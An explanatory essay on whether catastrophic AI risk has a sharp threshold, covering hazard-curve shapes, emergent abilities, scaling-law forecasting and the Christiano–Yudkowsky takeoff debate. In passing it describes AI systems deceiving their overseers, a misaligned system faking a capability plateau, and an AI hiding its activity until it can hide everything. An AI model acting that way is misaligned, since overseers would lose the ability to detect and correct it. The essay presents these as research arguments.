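# Does catastrophic AI risk have a sharp threshold, or does it rise continuously with capability?

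## What would it mean for AI risk to have a threshold?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over powerful AI systems. Researchers who take this possibility seriously generally expect the danger to grow as AI systems become more capable, but they disagree about how. Some think there is a threshold below which systems are close to harmless and above which they could end civilisation. Others think the danger rises gradually and no single system marks its beginning.

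Capability here means what an AI system can do. Developers and outside evaluators measure it with tests, and one common measure is the length of the tasks a system can finish. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the evaluation group METR updates as it tests new models, gives each model a "time horizon". A horizon of two hours means METR predicts the model will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

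Catastrophic harm has no single definition. California's SB 53 (2025; text from the AGORA archive) sets the minimum at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers far worse outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. AI could become capable of harm on California's scale long before it could cause any of these, so a claim that AI risk has a threshold is incomplete unless the harm is specified.

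A risk curve plots the probability or expected size of catastrophic harm from AI against capability, and whether the risk has a threshold depends on the curve's shape. Many of the models behind such curves use a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet.

### Five shapes

Write c for capability, r(c) for risk at that capability, and c₀ for some particular level.

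The simplest threshold is a jump, where risk is zero below c₀ and takes some value p from c₀ upwards. A milder threshold is a kink, where risk is zero up to c₀ and then rises from zero, for instance as r(c) = k(c − c₀). Danger still begins at a definite level, but going slightly past it adds only a little risk.

A single formula can describe either a sudden jump in risk or a gradual rise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) set the hazard rate at zero while the most capable AI is at or below a safety level, and at λ₀ + φ(D) once it is a distance D above that level. The function φ starts at zero and never falls as D grows. The hazard jumps at the safety level if λ₀ is positive, and has a kink there if λ₀ is zero and φ rises. The safety level also rises over time as safety research and institutions improve, so the threshold need not stay at a fixed capability.

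Steep and gradual rises are both continuous, since risk passes through every value between low and high, but a steep rise does so over a narrower range of capability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an example of a gradual rise, using economic consumption in place of capability. The yearly extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so when consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount each year. In a second version, the hazard levels off at a ceiling.

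The last shape, a tipping point, involves feedback. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes an AI system with a stable safe state that exists only while some control parameter stays below a critical value. Past that value, the safe state vanishes and the system moves to a distant state. Perrier doesn't settle on what the parameter would be, but candidates include training compute and the strength of attacks on an AI model's constraints. The paper's account of the tipping point is a toy model without data.

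A textbook equation shows why this differs from a plain jump. Let x be the state of a system, changing at the rate a + x². When a = −1, x settles at −1 and returns there after any disturbance that leaves it below +1. When a rises above zero, x has no resting point and climbs without limit. Suppose x reaches 2 before anyone reacts. Returning a to −1 does not stop the climb, because x still changes at the rate −1 + 4 = 3. Operators would have to push a below −4 to bring x down, whereas with a plain jump, returning below c₀ removes the risk.

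### One curve at two widths

In the logistic curve r(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − c₀)/w)), the width w determines whether risk rises steeply or gradually with capability. In this example, capability is a score on a 100-point test and c₀ is 50. The figures below are calculated from the formula and are not estimates of any real danger.

| Test score | Risk if w = 10 | Risk if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12% | about 0 |
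| 45 | 38% | under 0.01% |
| 49 | 48% | 12% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 51 | 52% | 88% |
| 55 | 62% | over 99.99% |
| 70 | 88% | about 100% |

The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4 times w, which is 44 points on the wide curve and 2.2 points on the narrow one. A developer whose successive models score 45 and 55 would see the narrow curve as a jump, because neither model scores in the range where most of the rise happens. Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar curve to argue that several changes can combine into a steep increase in harm without any mathematical discontinuity. They add that nobody has calibrated the curve.

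### The choice of axes

How steep a curve looks depends on its axes. Training compute is one choice for the horizontal axis, and SB 53 uses it to cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute is easy to count but can mislead. If a system began to improve itself, its power could rise sharply while the compute supplied to it stayed constant, and the chart would show a vertical line even though the change was continuous in time. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, notes in *Continuity Assumptions* that the leap from the Go program AlphaGo to its successor AlphaZero looks much less abrupt when plotted against learning effort instead of time. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress would have produced the same gain, so the size of the discontinuity depends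 on the metric and on how one extends the old trend.

Risk that rises gradually with capability can still rise sharply over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at nearly everything. Its baseline assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over that period. In the model, three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which makes that half three times as dangerous as the first but doesn't amount to a sharp threshold. But AI speeds up AI research, and at full speed the second half takes only the last 3 months. If the whole period lasts 18 months, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes in a closely related scenario, the average hazard in those 3 months is 15 times the average in the 15 months before.

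The choice of vertical axis matters as much. Gan converts a cumulative hazard of H to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for twelve months gives H = 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of a catastrophe during that year. If the hazard rate instead jumps from zero to 0.02 a month and stays there, a chart of the hazard rate will show the jump. A chart of cumulative probability will show only a kink where the probability starts to rise from zero, reaching 2 percent after a month, 21 percent after a year and 70 percent after five years. Two people reading these charts correctly could therefore disagree about whether the same danger has a jump.

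Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that long-term survival is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough for its sum over time to stay finite. A constant hazard rate, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the long run, so a flat hazard curve can be worse than a steep one.

Their model also shows that a plot of risk against capability can leave out how long society spends at each level. If danger comes from being at a given level of technology, the risk accumulated there is the hazard at that level divided by the speed at which society passes through it. Gan calls this state hazard. Step hazard, by contrast, comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard, and reduces total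 risk only if safety research lowers the risk curve enough in the meantime. The distinction between state and step hazards comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Expected harm is a third choice for the vertical axis. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) computes it for cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. It then adjusts for how the developer releases the model, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Models with the same capability can therefore carry different levels of risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that capabilities are indicators of risk, not measures of it. Its pilot study asked experts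 to turn results on a hacking benchmark into probabilities, which is one way to start drawing a risk curve from evidence, though the points on the curve are still judgements.

### Cliffs and "steep bits"

Kulveit's essay, from 2022, is about the difference between a true discontinuity and what he calls "steep bits". From far away the two look alike. He thinks that people's intuitions about which one to expect lie behind a large share of disagreements over AI safety, including but not limited to the debate over how fast AI will pass human level. Those who expect a cliff tend to sort AI systems into two boxes:

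| Before the cliff | After the cliff |
|---|---|
| Systems that cannot reason far outside their training data | General systems whose abilities carry over widely |
| Weak systems, which will not kill anyone but cannot help with alignment either | Strong systems, which could help with alignment but kill by default if misaligned |
| Systems that may be misaligned but are poor at deception | Systems that model their overseers and deceive them without being noticed |
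| Weak acts | "Pivotal acts", single actions large enough to change humanity's prospects |

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If the table is accurate, lessons from the left column are of little use in the right column, and the first attempt to align a dangerous system has to succeed.

If capabilities grow continuously, there would be intermediate systems, including some that are somewhat better than people in some fields but still bad at planning a takeover, and some that try to deceive but do it clumsily. Researchers could test alignment methods on these systems and fail more than once. They could also align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help align the next. Kulveit's example is a set of "tripwires", tasks that test for deception throughout training. If deceptive ability grows continuously, a model would not go from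 hopeless at deception to lethally good at it in one training step, so the developer could stop when its score starts to climb. A clumsy attempt at deception would also persuade more people of the risk than an argument could.

Kulveit thinks AI could be dangerous even with continuity. He describes worlds in which each system is almost perfectly aligned but people still end up powerless, with no idea what is going on around them.

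One objection is that a continuous slope can still be too steep to be useful. One commenter asked Kulveit whether it makes any practical difference if AI goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in an instant or over 24 hours. Another said that the distinction disappears once the change "gets inside your OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Continuity Assumptions* suggested asking for a limit on the slope, which mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. Such a limit is more useful than continuity alone, but only if it is low enough. Even the narrow logistic curve has one, since its slope never exceeds 50 percentage points of risk per point of test score.

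Kulveit replied that developers control how long training lasts. With good monitoring, they could stop partway up even a 24-hour slope, and he thought an earlier, smaller accident might give them reason to have that monitoring. His critic still expected developers to waste even a year or two on the slope, because the safety problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause. Someone else suggested that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at about human level while it continued to improve.

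### Comparing the rise with the response

This exchange suggests testing whether risk rises faster than people can measure the change and respond. If it does, the rise is a jump for practical purposes, whatever its mathematical form. The time the rise takes is the range of capability over which it happens, divided by the speed at which capability is growing.

If measuring and responding together take three and a half months, whether each of the two logistic curves leaves enough time depends on both its shape and the pace of development. If test scores grow by 2 points a month, the wide curve takes 22 months to go from 10 to 90 percent, which leaves plenty of time, but the narrow one takes about a month, which is too short. At 20 points a month, the wide curve also rises too quickly. At half a point a month, even the narrow curve takes more than four months, which is long enough. Slowing development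 can therefore turn a practical jump back into a slope, but it cannot do this for a true jump, because a true jump has no width.

Measurement alone takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and since May 2026 its page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Studies of whether AI helps people do serious harm are slower. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that large trials with human participants can take months, while new models appear from week to week.

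Response times vary even more, depending on what the response is. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Halting a training run could be quicker still. Making a dangerous model safe could take much longer. In Gan's scenario, a developer that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the hazard, and at least 17.2 months to bring the most capable model under a proposed monthly limit. If most of the hazard falls within a 3-month period, there is time for a METR evaluation and barely enough to halve the hazard once, but not enough to bring the model under the limit. The same rise in hazard can therefore be gradual for a developer that only needs to stop but sharp for one that needs to fix the problem. Stopping is also only a partial remedy, since state hazard continues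 for as long as the existing model remains in use.

Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar comparison of times and point out two limits. A slow response does not prove that safeguards will fail, because existing restrictions may cover a new ability before anyone has studied it, and developers can hold a model back until controls are ready. Safeguards can also fail when capability rises slowly and smoothly, because the margin of safety can still shrink if control improves more slowly than capability.

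### Why the shape matters

The shape of the risk curve affects how much warning people can expect. If risk rises gradually enough to learn from, weaker systems cause smaller accidents first, but a clean safety record below a true jump is no evidence about the risk above it. The shape also matters for policies that require stronger safeguards at named levels of capability. A jump or kink where danger begins is an obvious place to set such a level, while on a gradual curve any choice is partly a convention, though it may still be useful. Rival developers' reasons to hold back when others might not can also depend on the risk they face. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, both race if the hazard beyond the safety level is low, because the extra profit outweighs the added chance of losing everything. If the hazard is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm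 has its own reason to wait for safety to catch up.

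## Do AI abilities appear suddenly as models are scaled up?

If AI abilities appear suddenly as models are scaled up, danger could jump too, and nobody could study a dangerous ability beforehand in slightly weaker models. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers scale a model up by giving it more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and more text, both of which take more compute. A model's average error in predicting text, called its pretraining loss, falls so regularly with scale that researchers can describe it with simple formulas called scaling laws. It is much harder to tell from the loss what a model will be able to do.

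### The early evidence

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues drew attention to this mismatch in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). OpenAI's GPT-3 came in several sizes, and versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. Accuracy was 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 percent. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 percent.

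Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's performance on one task to predicting the weather on one day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves. They warned that harmful abilities might also appear suddenly. But GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell from its addition scores whether the ability jumped or improved gradually over that thirteenfold range.

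*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper's examples come from several model families. Arithmetic performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² training operations in GPT-3 and at about 10²³ in Google's LaMDA. Some techniques were emergent too. Prompting LaMDA to write out its reasoning before answering did not help until training used about 10²³ operations.

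The most instructive case is a test called Word in Context, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM then beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute, so the flat scores had misled experts about what more scale would do.

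Wei and colleagues thought that better training data could lower the scale at which an ability appears. They also suspected that some jumps came from how the tasks were scored. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, models gave the right answers steadily higher probability as they got larger, even while accuracy stayed flat. They considered this explanation incomplete because it didn't let anyone predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply.

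### How scoring can make a slope look like a cliff

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that how answers were scored explained most of the reported jumps. Suppose a model gets each token of an n-token answer right with probability p, and errors are independent. An exact-match score gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so the average score is pⁿ.

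| Chance that each token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as p, the probability of getting each token right, rises. The exact-match score for a 20-token answer stays close to zero until p is about 0.8, then climbs from 12 to 82 percent as p goes from 0.90 to 0.99. Longer answers require a higher p for the same score. A model scores 50 percent on 5-token answers when p is 0.87, but on 20-token answers only when p is 0.966.

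Small tests make the rise look even sharper. A model with a true score of 0.08 percent will get nothing right on a 100-question test about 92 percent of the time, so it will seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scale by assuming that the loss per token, −ln p, falls as a power of the number of parameters N. Then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α is negative, and the exact-match score is exp(−n(N/c)^α). Anyone who knew how p grew in small models could predict the whole exact-match curve, including the steep part. They acknowledge that treating the tokens as independent is a simplification.

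"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability can result from how answers are scored. It used four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. With many more test questions, even the smallest models had accuracy above chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as pⁿ, the chance of getting all n tokens right if each is independently right with probability p.

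They then looked at where other researchers had reported emergence in BIG-Bench. Exact match and a multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92 percent of the cases that Wei had listed by hand. The multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model's most probable option is correct and none otherwise, so a tiny shift in probability can move the score from zero to full credit. LaMDA's jumps on this grade disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergence in image-reconstruction networks, which improved smoothly with size, by counting only images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

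Schaeffer and colleagues write that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they say they are not denying that language models can have emergent abilities. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, went further, suggesting that the paper might put worries about unpredictable abilities "to bed". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

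There is also the practical objection that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the steep curve is the relevant one for someone who needs the complete answer. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want. They showed that smooth underlying improvement can produce the steep rise, which makes the rise easier to predict but no less steep for the user.

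### Abilities that stay flat under other metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, testing them during training, and 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same architecture and the same training mix of English and Chinese text. Models of different sizes but the same loss scored about the same on 12 sets of test questions.

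On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. On these, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics to see whether the flat stretch would disappear. The probability that models gave to the correct option still began to rise sharply only once loss was below the threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but this was misleading. The score adds up the squared errors over all the options, and lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 percent scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models did no better than that until loss reached the threshold. A model can improve towards 0.75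 from a worse score just by becoming less confident in wrong guesses, without learning any answers. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that an ability has been growing all along.

Du and colleagues found that scores start to improve abruptly when loss falls below 2.2, but then climb gradually. Forecasters could not have predicted the ability by extending earlier scores, which showed no trend, but they could have detected it while it was still weak if they had kept testing.

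The 2.2 figure applies only to their data and their way of dividing text into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning level. The link between loss and ability seems to hold more widely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their architectures and tokenisers differ. It is still unclear why hard tasks should need a particular loss. One hypothesis, the quantization model, is that networks learn separate skills one by one and that a hard task needs several of them.

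Sharper changes happen within a single training run. The best-studied example is the formation of induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises a 2022 study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly, at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before that, earlier text in a passage improved the models' predictions of later text by less than 0.15 nats, a logarithmic unit. Afterwards the improvement was about 0.4 nats, which means the models gave the right token about one and a half times as much probability as they would have without the earlier text. This measure is continuous, so pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the jump.

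Small networks trained on arithmetic can change even more abruptly. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then learns the general rule. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes a theory by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel in which memorising and generalising are two competing states and the network flips from one to the other, as in a first-order phase transition in physics. Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, and its output shifted abruptly from fragments to proper words at a point where the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Their experiment covers only one very small model, but the result is consistent with the others.

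None of this shows that the most advanced models will gain abilities in jumps as developers make them larger. Induction heads form within the first few billion tokens of training, and developers now train on trillions, so any finished model went through that change early in its training.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

The definition of emergence requires a change to be both sudden and unpredictable, but a sudden change can be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows this for induction heads, the components that let a model copy repeated sequences. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points, and they learned to copy after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. An induction head depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. When this simpler component formed, Howe predicted that copying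 would follow about 975 steps later, which gave notice of about 15 percent of the run. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and copying appeared within that interval in all 15 of the others. Training loss predicted the order in which the models would learn to copy equally well, but it gave only 50 steps of notice.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it under new conditions. The interval was right in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and sparser repetition, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportion, with the alarm coming about 84 percent of the way to the ability.

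False alarms were a more serious problem. In a language designed to make the simpler component useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all 10 runs where copying could never develop. Howe eliminated these errors by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. The experiments used very small models and tested a single ability whose workings researchers already understand.

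For most abilities nobody knows of such a precursor, so forecasters have to extrapolate from test scores. This is difficult when every small model scores near zero, because very different curves fit those scores. Researchers have tried replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, sampling each question many times until a weak model succeeds, and training small models on the task itself to measure how much training they need. The first method no longer measures what forecasters want to predict, and the second soon requires a lot of compute.

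The newest method makes the test easier by degrees. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give models part of a worked solution, either its first portion or the whole text with some of the words masked. In another version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the weaker model produces. They then fit one formula to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

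C is the logarithm of training compute or of model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is the logistic function. F is the floor at which weak models perform, while L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped part. In the formula, more help has the same effect as more scale, and the data determine how much scale a given amount of help is equivalent to. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

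Their cleanest trial used Delphi, a family of open models trained with the same recipe, using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. On GSM8K, the Delphi models score close to zero until about 10²² operations. When the researchers showed them solutions with half the words masked, every model above 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored over 7 percent. Using only models of up to 10²⁰ operations and help from the stronger model, the researchers predicted the largest model's accuracy to within 3 points. That model scored 25.9 percent and used a thousand times as much compute as any they had fitted. A standard scaling law gave a prediction 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when models of up to 10²² operations were included.

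Across the maths tests GSM8K and AIME and a hard general exam called Humanity's Last Exam, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In its worst case, the standard method used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to predict a score of almost 100 percent for a model that scored 12. The forecast using hints was off by 3 points. Averaging the forecasts from the two kinds of partial solution beat the standard method in 17 of 19 trials.

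The accuracy depends on doing enough training runs at each scale. The mean error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points with only one run at each level of compute. Lourie and colleagues found something similar for pretraining loss in models with as few as 4 million parameters. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 training settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Some past failures to predict large models from small ones may therefore have happened because the small models were badly tuned.

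The hinted forecasts have also not been tested on some important cases. The 19 trials exclude families in which no model scored above zero, so they do not show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Delphi was the only family built as a series of comparable models. The method needs worked solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried it on dangerous abilities or on long tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

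A different approach gives smaller errors, though probably on an easier problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. Its mean absolute error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, against 3.56 percent for logistic scaling laws. A low average can still include a large error on a single task, which matters if that task is dangerous.

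Outside controlled families of models, prediction is still poor. Lourie and colleagues cite their 2025 finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably, and add that a better metric removes some of the irregularity but not all. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple laws in controlled conditions, but emergent abilities, noisy metrics and differences in training methods frequently break those laws in realistic ones. Training after the main phase can also bring out a model's latent abilities, so two models with similar compute may perform very differently. A developer with well-tuned small models and a test with worked solutions can thus hope for a prediction error of a few points, but there is no comparable error figure for a rival's model, about which outsiders know little more than its compute.

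### Why a predictable ability can still be a sudden danger

All of these methods forecast only abilities that somebody has already named and built a test for, and better scaling laws would not remove that limit. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that developers may not know most of what a model can do even after training it, because people can ask it about anything. They illustrated this by having language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Nobody had designed the models for this use, and Ganguli and colleagues thought nobody should adopt it.

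A low average score can also be a poor guide to danger. If a model succeeds 2 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, someone who can make 50 attempts and check the results has a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam by average accuracy and by how many problems they solved at least once in 50 tries. The two rankings were almost unrelated, so when scores are near zero, which of two models is more capable depends on how many attempts the user can make.

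The exact-match arithmetic also applies to harm. If an attack fails unless every step works, a model that improves smoothly at each step will be unlikely to complete the attack until late in that improvement, when its chance of success will rise quickly. In that case, Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation accounts for the sudden rise but does not make it less dangerous.

If the risk curve is steep, even an accurate forecast of ability may be little help in predicting risk. Suppose a developer predicts a test score of 50, give or take 3 points. On the wide logistic curve from the earlier example, the risk is between 43 and 57 percent, which is precise enough to plan with. On the narrow curve, the risk could be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 99 percent.

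## Is AI progress as a whole likely to jump?

Individual abilities can appear abruptly while AI progress as a whole stays smooth, because gains on different tasks come at different times and average out. Researchers have argued for years about whether progress will stay smooth during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If it does, people will have some experience with nearly superhuman systems before they have to deal with superhuman ones, whereas they may have none if progress jumps.

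### Christiano's case for continuity

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for continuity in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He counted a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now.

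Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. Competition for profit makes this likely. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made huge profits for those six months. Christiano also thought that few technologies had depended on one missing insight, and that AI had depended on such insights less than most. He likewise expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it.

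Christiano expected AI's usefulness to rise steadily because developers are trying to improve it. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but are nowhere near 10 percent of the way to building a nuclear plant. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build things. A process can improve its target steadily while other qualities change very quickly, as features of a product often do when nobody is trying to improve them.

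### Yudkowsky's and Soares's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that every powerful system will have precursors but denied that their effects must be proportionate. A precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the ability. His example was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which added little to earlier AI techniques yet broke the trend in Go. He added that 95 percent of an ability does not always produce 95 percent of the effect. For example, an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything.

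Yudkowsky also rejected economic growth as a measure of takeoff. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep growth at about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. This is a fair criticism of the four-year test, because growth depends on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. If adoption were slow enough, the economy might never double in four years even if capability rose smoothly.

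He accepted that AI developers optimize for different things than natural selection did, but thought human evolution was still informative because a fairly small number of genetic changes gave humans mastery of many new fields at once. He inferred that there must be small design changes that bring very broad gains, and that AI developers might find one before less general systems have had time to transform the economy.

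Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, makes a similar argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He points out that the arrival of humans put a sharp kink in long-running trends such as how fast and how high animals could travel and how much they could carry. He expects AI to take a "sharp left turn", when its abilities begin to work well in fields far from its training but its alignment does not. The turn doesn't depend on self-improvement, since humans outdid other animals without redesigning their own brains.

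AI Impacts is unconvinced. Humans may owe much of their success to language and shared inventions rather than to far better individual minds. If so, the human example may not apply well to AI, which learns from human writing from the start. In any case, a single example can show that a broad, rapid gain is possible, but it gives little evidence of how likely one is when developers are looking for every profitable improvement along the way.

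The two sides disagree more about which curves matter than about whether smooth curves exist. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* noted that Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to be able to draw some smooth curves of AI progress afterwards, but don't expect those curves to measure what has the most practical impact.

### Fission and brain size

Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on its website, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, uses a nuclear chain reaction to explain how a smooth change in a cause can have a drastic effect. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. Adding a little uranium can raise this factor smoothly from just below one, where the reaction dies out, to just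 above one, where it runs away.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. If both reactions start with 1,000 neutrons, the difference after 100 generations is modest, with 905 neutrons in the first and 1,105 in the second. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has almost certainly died out and the second has about 22 million neutrons. The gap grows quickly in real time only because each generation lasts well under a second.

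The page's other example is brain size. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have the same main parts, with no special module for engineering. They grew gradually, but that growth was enough to make humans vastly more capable than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI can probably cross a similar threshold, though they say nobody knows what the human threshold was or how close AI is to it.

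Size alone seems unlikely to explain a jump. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and the page cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which came out four years later. That is more than six threefold increases, and GPT-4 did not far surpass humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several factors may each have to be good enough before the whole system works, and that AI may still lack one, such as long-term memory. They could be right, but then no particular increase in size without a jump could count against the theory.

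They add that their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't require a threshold, only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. A threshold matters to them because it leaves less time to act, much as hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and then two days to travel the rest.

Christiano's side would say that takeoff speed affects the outcome, since a gradual takeoff gives people weaker systems to learn from. Yudkowsky expects this not to help, because he thinks that if operators noticed a system hiding things and stopped to fix it, they would fail, and someone else would go ahead anyway. So whether takeoff speed affects the danger depends on how hard alignment is and whether competitors would also stop.

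### How often technologies have jumped

History offers some evidence on how common jumps are. Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes could not fly under power at all, rather than merely flying more slowly. In a follow-up discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano replied that the Wright Flyer had to improve a lot before it mattered, and that aviation became more like an industry as it improved.

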